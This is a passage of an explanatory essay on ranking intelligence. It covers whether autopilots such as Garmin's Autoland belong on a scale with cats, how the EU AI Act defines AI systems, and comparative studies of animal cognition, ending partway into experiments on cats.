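People sometimes call an autopilot an *expert system*, a program that draws conclusions from rules obtained from human experts. A medical expert system might contain the rules "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" and "if you suspect meningitis, recommend a spinal fluid test". Given both symptoms, it would apply the first rule, then the second, and recommend the test. The rules are separate from the general procedure that applies them, so developers can add a rule about measles without changing the procedure.

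Strictly speaking, a classical autopilot is a feedback controller, not an expert system. Its altitude-hold loop repeatedly multiplies the altitude error by a gain. It has no list of rules and doesn't reason from one conclusion to the next. Engineers built early autopilots from gyroscopes and mechanical linkages, with no program.

The two still have a lot in common. An autopilot switches modes using if-then rules that people wrote. More importantly for the ranking, both are usually fixed-function systems. Most arguments for excluding one would also apply to the other.

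### An autopilot that lands the aircraft

Some newer systems do much more than hold a course. Garmin's Autoland can take over in an emergency, choose an airport and land there without help from a pilot. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator as saying the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet.

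The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They left it on because the situation was complex, and it landed the plane safely near Denver, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The FAA confirmed the activation, and Garmin called it the first start-to-finish use in an actual emergency. More than 1,700 aircraft have the system. King Air Magazine reports that a company had installed it in this plane ten months earlier.

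During the flight, Autoland broadcast automated radio messages of "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. ABC News repeated this at first but later corrected its story. The operator blamed the system's reporting functions. Autoland seems to have sent the messages because it was active, with no way to tell what condition the pilots were in.

Autoland handles more kinds of problem than altitude hold. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain and runways, and it keeps controllers informed. Few people without flying lessons could do all that. But Autoland's designers planned for these tasks and set its limits. For instance, it doesn't work if the aircraft runs out of fuel, while a human pilot can still look for a field to glide to.

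### The case for leaving them out

The usual argument for excluding autopilots is that their designers solved the problem. Engineers worked out how pitch affects altitude and chose the gain, and the autopilot only carries out their solution. An ordinary autopilot also can't learn, so it would fly into the same stall on every flight if pilots kept giving it the same bad command. It can't take on a new kind of task unless an engineer adds it.

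Excluding autopilots from the scale is different from ranking them at the bottom. Anyone who excludes them has to give up the everyday view that a cat is more intelligent than an autopilot, because without autopilots on the scale that claim isn't true. It is more like saying that a cat is more honest than a mirror.

People who exclude autopilots from the comparison also need a general rule for what to exclude, because otherwise they have only decided about one machine. The table applies four possible rules to an altitude-hold autopilot and four harder cases.

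| Case | Does it learn? | Is it broad? | Is the competence its own? | Is the inner process of the right kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude-hold autopilot | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Flight controller that adjusts its own gains | A little | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Neural network that developers froze after training | It did | Depends on the network | Mostly | Unclear |
| Digger wasp's inborn nesting routine | No | No | It comes from evolution | Unclear |
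| Machine that looks up every reply in a list | No | Yes, in conversation | No | No |

### Learning and breadth

Learning looks like the most natural rule because it separates the military autopilot from the cat, but it would also admit some other autopilots. In the 1960s, Honeywell supplied an adaptive control system for one of the X-15 rocket planes. The system raised its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it again, so it found suitable settings during flight. The airspeed rule in the military manual doesn't find its own settings, because its designers fixed the gain for each speed in advance. A learning requirement would therefore admit the X-15's controller and exclude the military autopilot, although they do much the same job.

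Neural networks are a harder case. Training adjusts a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers often freeze them before releasing it. If a system must still be able to learn to count as intelligent, a network would stop counting once its weights were frozen, which seems odd because it could still do everything else it could do the day before.

Learning also comes in degrees. A frozen language model can pick up a pattern from examples in a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. On a much smaller scale, the extra term in altitude hold builds up until it cancels the effect of steadily sinking air, and is lost when the autopilot is switched off. Few people would call that learning, but it is hard to say how much more the autopilot would have to do to count as learning.

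Breadth is also a difficult basis for excluding autopilots. NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, a white paper for a workshop in 2000, includes a proposal by the engineer L. Fogel to measure intelligence by the diversity of purposes a system can achieve in a range of environments. This is a reason to rank narrow systems low, but excluding them requires a minimum breadth, and any minimum that excludes Autoland might also exclude some simple animals. The everyday argument already ranks candidates by how many kinds of problem they can solve, so a minimum would penalise the autopilot twice for the same weakness.

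### Where the competence came from

A third rule would admit a system only if its competence is its own. The digger wasp is a good test, because its nesting skill is largely inborn. In a well-known story, a wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, supposedly even after forty repetitions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the wasp a standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

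The evidence is much messier than the story. In *The Sphex story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) traced it to observations that the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879, and found that results had been mixed from the start. Some of Fabre's wasps gave up the routine after a few rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Digger wasps can also learn. When the biologist Niko Tinbergen moved a ring of pine cones from around a nest, returning wasps of another species searched inside the ring instead of at the nest.

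Even a wasp that did repeat itself forever would be a problem for the third rule, because it didn't work out its routine any more than an autopilot worked out its gain. If inborn skill counts as the wasp's own, defenders of the rule have to explain why evolution can give an animal competence of its own but engineers can't give it to a machine.

*Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* argues that survival needs shape the intelligence of an evolved species and are the proper measure of it, and that nobody can currently give an artificial system a suitable equivalent. This is a real difference between cats and autopilots. But the paper concludes only that machines can't currently be intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are, so they might still be intelligent in other ways. Excluding autopilots on this basis would also mean excluding every other machine, however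 capable.

The rule also treats identical systems differently. Suppose one engineer calculates that the best gain is 0.02, and another runs a training program that tries thousands of values in a simulator and settles on 0.02. Only the second autopilot would have learnt its skill, but both would respond identically to every error. They would therefore be equally good at achieving goals, even if the engineers deserved different amounts of credit.

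### The machine that looks everything up

The best argument for looking inside a system is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a team of programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

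Nobody could build this machine. Even if a person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, 27 turns would allow 10^81 sequences of remarks, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle. It would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers would already have thought of the pun and put it in the list.

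Block held that if engineers gave a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. His argument therefore doesn't imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers.

An altitude-hold autopilot falls somewhere between these two machines. It calculates its response to an altitude error of exactly 37 feet rather than looking it up, and probably no engineer ever considered that case. But engineers did choose the formula, which is good for little besides holding altitude. Block admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, so the argument doesn't show how much would be enough.

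The NIST white paper describes the AI pioneer Allen Newell's idea that an ideally intelligent system would use anything it knows whenever it is relevant to a goal. A basic autopilot falls far short of this. Its flight director receives the airspeed, but its vertical-speed mode can still slow the aircraft until it stalls. Engineers can add a safeguard, but then the engineers, not the autopilot, have noticed that airspeed matters. A cat that knows where a door is can use that knowledge to reach food or to escape from a dog. Newell's idea seems the most promising way to explain what autopilots lack, but it is also a matter of degree.

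Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block also used "intelligent" to mean roughly having thought or reason, and explicitly set aside the sense a ranking uses, in which one person is more intelligent than another. A tester who ranks systems by how well they achieve goals could accept that Block's machine has no thoughts and still give it a high score for conversation.

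### Ranking autopilots low instead

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it better to describe simple machines modestly than to leave them out. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that it is sometimes correct to attribute beliefs and wants to a machine, provided one does so conservatively. In a 1983 draft, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines*, he gave the example of an electric blanket whose instructions warned that a control left on a cold window sill would "think" the whole room was cold and make the bed too hot. McCarthy thought this was a good way to put it, but he credited the control with at most three thoughts (it's too hot, it's too cold and it's OK) and saw no basis for saying that it believed it was a thermostat.

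McCarthy compared leaving out such simple systems to starting the number system at two. People don't need numbers to count nothing or a single thing, but arithmetic works much better with zero and one. Similarly, a scale of intelligence may be easier to understand if it includes systems that have almost no intelligence.

The working definition of intelligence used here requires only the ability to achieve goals. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees whether or not it believes anything, so the definition avoids the philosopher John Searle's objection to McCarthy's view that thermostats have beliefs. Searle called that view an all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces.

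Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) holds that talk of beliefs is worthwhile when it helps people predict something they didn't already know. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. This works for an autopilot. If ice blocks the opening to its air-pressure sensor at 5,000 feet, it "believes" it is still at that height and does nothing as the aircraft drifts down. By contrast, saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing new. Dennett saw no sharp point between a simple thermostat and a person at which real beliefs begin.

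Talking about what an autopilot wants adds little, because an engineer can make the same predictions from its design. Nobody has the design of a cat, so people would find it very hard to predict what a cat will do without talking about what it wants. This difference fits the everyday ranking of cats above autopilots, but it partly reflects how much the observer knows. A passenger who has never heard of feedback control might need to talk about what the autopilot wants too.

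Other researchers have included simple machines. The NIST white paper puts thermostats and other purely reactive machines "on the low end of the scale", and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would cover humans, dogs, flies and expert systems.

### Is exclusion principled?

Leaving autopilots out of the comparison can be reasonable. A psychologist who studies how animals learn has no reason to test an autopilot, because it falls outside the subject. Someone could also make learning a condition of intelligence, as long as they set the rule before testing anything, apply it to every candidate and accept the odd results. For example, the rule would admit the X-15's controller and exclude some frozen neural networks.

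Excluding the autopilot is less principled if the tester objects to it only after seeing the scores. On a list of tasks from a flight manual, the autopilot would beat the cat. Removing the autopilot would then remove the embarrassing result but keep the list that produced it, and the same list might misjudge a bird or a robot. It would be better to keep the autopilot and ask whether the list gives too much weight to flying, although this also assumes that the cat should win. A tester can reduce the risk of that assumption shaping the test by choosing the tasks and the rule for what to include before seeing any results.

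People who think learning is essential to intelligence don't need to exclude autopilots from the comparison. They can give a fixed-function autopilot a score of zero, as Chollet's definition does, and rank the cat above it.

### Where the European Union draws the line

European Union lawmakers had to draw a similar line because the EU's AI Act applies only to "AI systems". Under the Act, such a system must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Recital 12*, the Act's explanatory note on this definition, excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge, which in expert systems usually consists of rules written by people.

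The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on the definition in February 2025. A later version, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dates from July. They don't require a system to learn after its release, so a frozen network can qualify. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis count as AI, but a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by fixed rules is listed as an example of a system that doesn't. The guidelines also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical systems that count.

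The guidelines don't mention autopilots. An altitude-hold autopilot probably falls outside the definition, because it follows fixed rules that people programmed. Autoland is harder to classify because it has to choose between airports, and the guidelines list search and optimisation among the techniques that can make something an AI system.

Two of the reasons for exclusion are especially odd as guides to intelligence. The guidelines exclude some simple prediction systems because of their performance, even though these may technically use machine learning. In effect, a low score keeps a system off the scale. The guidelines also treat long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. This would count against autopilots because they are more than a century old, but a machine doesn't become less capable as people get used to it.

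Critics quickly noticed the inconsistencies. In *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples and thought they magnified the contradictions in recital 12. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticised the guidelines, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition of an AI system unchanged.

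The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But even a clear ruling would settle only which systems the Act covers. Lawmakers can reasonably leave out a machine because other laws already deal with its risks, and that doesn't affect whether the machine is less intelligent than a cat.

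## Comparing animal species with one another

Animals often fail tests for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. An animal may not see the test objects clearly, its paws may not suit the apparatus, or it may not be hungry. These problems complicate even the comparison of a cat with a pigeon, which ought to be easier than comparing a cat with an autopilot because both animals have senses and will work for food.

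Bitterman, who classed animals' performances as ratlike or fishlike, called such factors *contextual variables*. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes his 1965 list, which includes what a test demands of an animal's senses and movements, how hungry the animal is and how much it likes the reward. He already wondered whether anyone could rule all of these out.

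### Why the same test can be unfair

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, think that giving every species exactly the same test is no fairer than adapting the test to each species.

In the trap-tube task, an animal uses a tool to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Apes learnt much faster when they could pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away. Testers who had run only the pushing version would have underrated them. But once a tester changes a task to suit one species, that species' scores are hard to compare with another's. If the animal still fails, the reason is even harder to find.

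Differences in training can also hide a real gap. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) discusses a review that ranked black lemurs level with or above most monkeys and apes at learning which object goes with a reward. The lemurs had generally received five to fifteen times as many trials per problem as the other animals.

Bastos and Taylor recommend starting with an easier baseline task that needs the same senses and movements as the harder one. In one hard task, an experimenter hides food in a container, moves the container behind some screens and then shows that it is empty. The animal has to work out which screen the food is behind. In the baseline version, the food itself moves in plain view. An animal that passes the baseline and fails the hard version can evidently see the apparatus, wants the food and knows how to search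 for it. This makes a lack of understanding a more likely explanation for its failure, though the hard version may also demand more patience.

### Macphail's challenge

Macphail thought that nobody had shown any species of non-human vertebrate to be more intelligent than another. In 1985, he concluded that there were "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates". A qualitative difference would mean that one species had a mental mechanism that another lacked, and a quantitative one that both had the mechanism but one used it more efficiently. He made an exception for humans, who he thought had a language mechanism that other vertebrates lacked.

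This was a *null hypothesis*, a default that researchers keep until the evidence rules it out. Whenever one species did better than another, Macphail suspected that a contextual variable had caused the difference.

Experiments on pigeons give this suspicion some support. In a matching test, the bird sees a sample, such as a circle, and then must peck whichever of two choices is the same. It could do this by grasping the idea of sameness, or by memorising whether to peck left or right for each display. Experimenters tell these apart by switching to new stimuli, such as red and green. Chimpanzees and monkeys kept matching correctly after the switch. In early studies, pigeons either did not, or their success had other explanations.

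Later experimenters required 20 pecks at the sample before the choices appeared, which encouraged the pigeons to treat it as something to match. They also trained the birds with three stimuli instead of two, which raised the number of possible displays from 4 to 12 and made them harder to memorise. Colombo and Scarf report that these pigeons did as well as monkeys when the stimuli changed.

Something similar happened with lists. Pigeons can learn to peck four images in a fixed order, A, B, C, D. In an earlier study, an experimenter tested trained birds on every possible pair, all mixed together, and they did poorly on the pair B and C, as if they knew only the ends of the list. Colombo and Scarf instead placed 16 trials of B and C among the familiar four-image trials, and all four of their birds did well.

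Most commentators on Macphail's hypothesis were unconvinced. Its main weakness is that it may be impossible to refute. Macphail admitted that there is "no finite catalogue" of contextual variables, so a defender can always propose another. Zentall, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, finds the hypothesis more plausible than it first appears, but doubts that anyone could disprove it.

### Replies to Macphail

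Bastos and Taylor found a way to test part of it. If contextual variables explained all the differences between species, distant relatives should usually differ more than close ones, because it is harder to design a test that suits both species. But great apes, parrots and members of the crow family all pass the hard version of the hidden-food task, although apes and birds are only distantly related. Lemurs, which are much closer to apes than birds are, pass only the baseline. Ring doves, which are closer to crows than apes are, can find hidden food but can't track it inside a moving container.

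This is good but not conclusive evidence against Macphail. Apes, crows and parrots might be suited to the task for reasons unrelated to ancestry, such as a readiness to investigate objects.

Colombo and Scarf accept half of the hypothesis, since they see no evidence of qualitative differences but think there are quantitative ones. A pigeon, unlike a monkey, needs 20 pecks and a third stimulus before it shows that it can match. They argue that the main difference in intelligence between species is how carefully a tester has to arrange the conditions, because that reflects how flexible the animal's behaviour is.

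This ingeniously turns Macphail's excuse into a measure. However, the testers are primates too, and a species may need fewer adjustments just because it sees and handles things much as they do. The published record may also make species look more alike than they are. Bastos and Taylor point out that failures often go unpublished because they are hard to interpret. If researchers keep adjusting a test until a species passes, and publish only then, every species will eventually appear to pass every test.

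### Twenty-four kinds of primate

Deaner and colleagues tried to deal with contextual variables by combining many tests. A monkey might do worse than a chimpanzee on one test because the apparatus suits a chimpanzee's hands. If it also does worse on tests with different materials and demands, that explanation becomes less likely.

They compared only primates, most of which rely on sight and are good with their hands. They searched the literature up to February 2001 for tasks that rewarded the animals and had shown differences between species. They left out infants and animals raised in isolation, and pooled results only when the procedures were nearly identical. They grouped species by genus, so all macaques counted together. This gave them 24 genera, ranked on 30 procedures covering nine kinds of problem.

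In one kind of test, the animal had to manoeuvre food off a bent wire. In another, several strings crossed, and the animal could pull only one, so it first had to work out which was tied to the food. A third kind tested how long an animal could remember where it had seen food hidden.

Their statistical model gives each genus a hidden score on each procedure:

Z = θ + η + ε

Here θ is the general ability of the genus, η is its advantage or disadvantage on that kind of problem, and ε is random error. The genus with the better Z ranks higher. If primates had mostly separate skills, η would matter a lot, because a genus might be very good at string problems and very bad at memory problems. If the same genera did well on every kind of problem, θ would be enough to rank them.

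The general scores alone matched 194 of the 229 comparisons between pairs of genera (84.7%). Adding the η terms didn't improve this figure, and none of those terms differed reliably from zero. Great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) did best overall. When Deaner and colleagues made sure that no animal counted twice, the model matched 88.6% of the remaining comparisons.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the general scores match the test results. Deaner and colleagues estimated the scores from the same results they later used to check them, so the scores would have matched more than half of the comparisons even if the rankings had been random. Some rankings also rest on very few animals. In one memory test, the orangutan genus ranked first based on a single animal.

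Deaner and colleagues also had to rank some genera whose scores didn't differ significantly. If genus A did significantly better than C, but B came between them and didn't differ significantly from either, they generally ranked the three A, B, C. This made the results of each procedure look more like a total order than the scores justified, but it doesn't explain why the same genera kept doing well in different procedures.

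The nine kinds of problem all relied on sight, and none was social. Even on these problems, details of the test setup could affect the results. Macaques beat all three genera of great ape on one procedure, in which the objects were inside plexiglass bins. Researchers later found that these bins were very distracting for some species.

A high general score might not reflect a single ability either. Deaner and colleagues acknowledge that separate abilities could have evolved together, so that a genus with one usually had the others. They consider it a mistake to rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and say their results don't justify bringing back the ladder of nature.

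### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014, MacLean and colleagues compared 36 species, mostly mammals, by testing 567 animals on two tasks that Beran describes in *The comparative science of "self-control"*.

In the A-not-B task, the animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches the experimenter move it somewhere else. Searching in the old place counts as an error. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get the food inside. The experimenter then swaps the cylinder for a transparent one. The animal can now see the food but has to resist reaching straight for it, because the cylinder wall is in the way.

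Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. The size of the groups in which a species lives was a weak one.

Beran welcomed the size of the dataset but thought the result gave no insight into how self-control evolved. People often use "self-control" to mean giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is different from stopping a movement. Bastos and Taylor cite work on dogs in which an individual's success at one test of stopping didn't carry over even to other tests of stopping.

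The bigger problem is that MacLean and colleagues tested very few birds. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) reports that absolute brain size may not be the best predictor of performance once more birds are included. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these three species match great apes at holding back an unhelpful movement, despite having far smaller brains.

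New Caledonian crows did badly on the A-not-B task at first. Bastos and Taylor describe how experimenters then trained crows to follow human hands moving food between cups. After this training, the crows did about as well as great apes. The original task had apparently measured how well the birds followed a hand.

*Self-control has a social role in primates* is a 2025 re-analysis of the A-not-B results. The task used three cups, so guessing would succeed a third of the time, and only monkeys and apes did reliably better. Among other mammals, brain size had no clear relation to success. The paper takes these results as evidence that only monkeys and apes have this kind of self-control. That seems too strong, because it had only three scores for birds and one for rodents, and the crow results had already shown how much hand-tracking matters.

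### Puzzle boxes for carnivores

In 2016, Benson-Amram and colleagues tested whether animals from 39 carnivore species in nine families could open a puzzle box. *Big Cat Coalitions*, a study of brain regions in the cat family, reports that species with large brains for their body size did better, but that social species did no better than solitary ones. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, species with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better.

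A single puzzle box can't separate intelligence from persistence. The 2018 review *In what sense are dogs special?* mentions researchers who set problems for meerkats and suspected that the successful ones had mostly just kept trying. In *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* (2024), only 8 of 35 raccoons learnt to open a single-solution box, and those that explored it in more varied ways on their first visit were more likely to succeed. When members of one species differ this much, testing only a few may give a poor idea of the average.

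The broad comparison may also have missed differences within families. *Big Cat Coalitions* describes a similar test in which lions, which are social, did better than leopards and tigers, which are not.

### Which brain measure predicts success

| Study | Sample | Test | Best brain measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaner and colleagues, 2006 and 2007 | 24 primate genera | Nine kinds of problem | Absolute size |
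| MacLean and colleagues, 2014 | 36 species, mostly mammals | A-not-B and cylinder | Absolute size |
| Benson-Amram and colleagues, 2016 | 39 carnivore species | Puzzle box | Size relative to the body |

The primate result comes from a 2007 follow-up in which Deaner and others compared the general scores with brain measurements. *Bigger is smarter* (2007) reports that they think correcting for body size may be a mistake. Later primate research mostly supports this. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) concludes that absolute brain size, or the relative size of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer), consistently predicts cognitive ability better than relative brain size.

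Absolute brain size can't fully explain differences in intelligence between species. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. In a news release from Grand Valley State University, Deaner admitted that it is hard to imagine elephants and whales being smarter than people. He also noted that men generally have larger brains than women, with no consistent difference in IQ. He thought some correction for body size was probably necessary, and that the data covered too few species to settle the matter.

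The usual correction is the *encephalisation quotient* (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans have an EQ of 7 or 8, whales and dolphins about 3, and African elephants 1.3. EQ ranks humans first but gives elephants the same score as camels or squirrels.

EQ also depends on how fast the expected brain grows with the body. The usual formula is

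expected brain mass = c × (body mass)^b

Suppose one animal weighs 16 times as much as another and has a brain four times as heavy. If the exponent b is 0.75, close to what comparisons across mammals often give, the larger animal's brain should be 8 times as heavy, so that animal has the smaller relative brain size. *A farewell to EQ* compares males and females within primate species and estimates b at about 0.27. With that value, the larger animal's brain should be only 2.1 times as heavy, so that animal now has the larger relative brain size. Relative brain sizes calculated with the lower b fit the results of cognitive tests on primates better than EQ does.

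The different result for carnivores may be partly due to how bodies evolve. *Why big brains?* (2021) describes evidence that carnivores' brains have lagged behind changes in their body size, so a species whose body grew recently would have a brain that is misleadingly small for its body. No such lag has been found in primates. The tests could also explain the difference, since opening a box isn't much like remembering where food is.

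The evidence on brain size and intelligence in birds is mixed. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) found that both absolute and relative brain size predicted how well songbird species solved problems. Szabó and Exnerová (2026), in *To pull or push?*, mention several other studies that link brain size to test scores, but also cite tasks on which some birds match or outperform primates. Crows have small brains, but with a very large number of neurons in the part that performs most of the functions of a mammal's cortex, so neuron counts may be a better guide than brain weight.

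None of these measures can replace testing. Brain size seems informative about intelligence only because it predicts test scores, so any bias in the tests could also bias a ranking by brain size.

### A general factor within a species

Researchers can avoid many problems of comparing species by first comparing individuals of the same species. If mice that learn a maze quickly also learn smells quickly, a *general factor*, or g, can summarise that tendency. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for g within species and for a similar factor, G, between species.

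The best evidence within a species comes from mice. In sets of up to eight tasks, g usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in performance. Mice with a high g also did better at simple reasoning, such as working out what an unfamiliar item meant by eliminating the familiar ones. Differences in fear, stress or physical ability did not explain the result.

A figure of 30% or 40% is less impressive than it sounds, because the first factor always accounts for something. If n tasks all correlate with one another equally, at r, its share of the variation is

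(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With five unrelated tasks, r is 0 and the share is still 20%. In one study of 56 mice on five tasks, g accounted for 38%, which implies an average correlation of about 0.23. This tendency is real but weak, and a mouse's score on one task would be a poor guide to its score on the next.

Small samples make this worse. One study tested 11 bowerbirds on six tasks, and the first factor accounted for 44% of the variation in their scores. With so few birds, six unrelated tasks would typically produce a figure well over a third by chance.

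The results for primates are mixed. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Burkart and colleagues count the results as evidence for g. A study of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children found no g in either group. Another team later gave a similar set of tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find g. They estimated that about half of its variation was heritable, and the result held when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

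Because g is one of psychology's best-established findings in people, the failure to find it in the children suggests that the tests may have been at fault. Unreliable tests can hide a general factor. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, but the test of each ability correlates with its own retest at only 0.4, scores on the two tests will correlate at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) suggests that low reliability may explain why song sparrows had two factors instead of one, unlike most birds tested so far. But Bastos and Taylor describe a study of 200 pheasant chicks that found no consistent differences between individuals across three foraging tasks. They think the study mostly measured motivation.

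### A general factor between species

The existence of g within species does not show that one species is more intelligent than another. Suppose that crows with good memories are also good at getting around obstacles, and that the same is true of dogs. Crows could still have better memories than dogs on average but be worse at getting around obstacles. In that case, g would exist within each species, but there would be no G for ranking crows against dogs.

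Burkart and colleagues cite Deaner's general scores as evidence for G. Another study used reports of primate behaviour rather than laboratory tests. It counted reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving others. Across 62 species, one factor accounted for 65% of the variation, and it correlated with Deaner's scores. Agreement between such different methods is probably the best evidence for G in primates, although people have watched some species far more than others.

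Studies that test many individuals from several species at once have been less successful. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) analysed the performance of 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found neither g nor G. Burkart and colleagues suggest that scores from individuals are noisier than species averages, and that the species may have been too similar for G to show. Their explanation is reasonable but tentative, and it still needs testing.

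Even where a factor exists in two species, it may not be the same factor. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) raises the possibility that other animals' scores depend more on learning associations, while people are more likely to look for rules. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) makes the more basic point that g describes how scores vary in a population and doesn't measure how general any one individual is. A mouse with a high g does well on the tests compared with other mice, so g scores from different populations aren't properly comparable, even when the tests are the same.

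### A ladder, grades or separate profiles

For primates, the evidence supports a few broad grades. Great apes did better than every other group in Deaner's analysis, but the order below them is uncertain. The estimated probability that gibbons had done worse than the monkeys of Africa and Asia was only 51%, and after a correction for the number of comparisons, no two groups below the great apes differed reliably. Performance also varied within groups. Among the American monkeys, spider monkeys did markedly better than the rest and marmosets markedly worse.

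Studies of the crow family support both grades and separate profiles. Bastos and Taylor report that species that store food do better than other members of the family on a spatial task, but no better on a colour task. This looks like a specialised skill, which would help a bird find its stores. Pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500, seem to have a more general advantage. They beat two less social species on both spatial and colour versions of a task in which the rewarded option keeps changing.

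Across vertebrates, a partial order fits the evidence better than a single ranking. A chimpanzee probably ranks above a lemur, because it did better on a range of tests that suited both reasonably well. No similarly broad set of tests covers both ravens and macaques. Ravens do better than some mammals on tasks involving hidden food and transparent cylinders, but those results don't establish where ravens would rank overall.

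Even the scores for primates are ordinal, because Deaner and colleagues worked from rankings. The scores can't show how much more intelligent a chimpanzee is than a lemur.

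## Finding the cat's place

Neither of the large comparisons that covered carnivores included domestic cats. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, Benson-Amram and colleagues did not give their puzzle box to cats, dogs or raccoons, and MacLean and colleagues tested dogs but not cats for self-control. Any ranking of cats must therefore rely on experiments on cats, which began in the 1890s.

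### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, put fish outside and timed how long the cats took to escape. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1898) describes a typical box as 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high. A cat could open the door by pulling a wire loop, turning a wooden button or pressing a lever, depending on the box. The hardest boxes required three separate acts. Thorndike used twelve cats, all but one less than a year old.

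At first, most of the cats clawed and bit at everything and tried to squeeze out until they happened to work the catch. In the box with a loop at the front, cat 12 took 160 seconds to get out the first time. Its next four times were 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds, and on the last of 24 trials it took 7 seconds.

Thorndike argued that once a cat had worked out how the door opened, it would do the right thing immediately every time, so its escape times would drop suddenly and stay low. Instead, the times fell gradually and unevenly. He concluded that the cats didn't reason at all, and that pleasure "stamped in" whichever movement came just before the escape while the useless movements faded. A box with a thumb-latch gave him more evidence. Of eight cats, five got out, but only three learnt to go straight for the latch. The other two escaped several times and later failed, which they shouldn't have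 done if they had understood the latch.

This is good evidence that the cats learnt by trial and error, but it's weaker evidence that cats can't reason. In one box, the string ran outside, where the cat couldn't see it. In another, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked or scratched itself. He admitted that this made no more sense to a cat than it would to a person, and a person in that box would also have had to find the answer by chance. The slow learning in the button box is stronger evidence that cats can't reason, because the button was in view.

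Thorndike also thought a tester could rank one animal above another if it did better on every test of memory, speed of learning and how complex an act it could learn. He judged dogs more intelligent than cats, but he had tested only three dogs, and they were less hungry than the cats. He thought dogs seemed so clever mainly because they pay attention to people, which he called a bad reason for believing they were intelligent.

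Cats in later experiments were more flexible than Thorndike's results suggest. They found new solutions when experimenters changed the puzzle box, according to Live Science's *Are cats and dogs smarter than babies?* (4 January 2025).

### Objects that disappear

*Object permanence* is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* (Forman, Rowe and Leavens, 2025) sets out the stages that psychologists use for infants. At stage 4, a child can find a toy after watching someone hide it. At stage 5, the child can follow it through several hiding places. At stage 6, reached at 18 to 24 months, the child can work out where it went even without seeing the last move.

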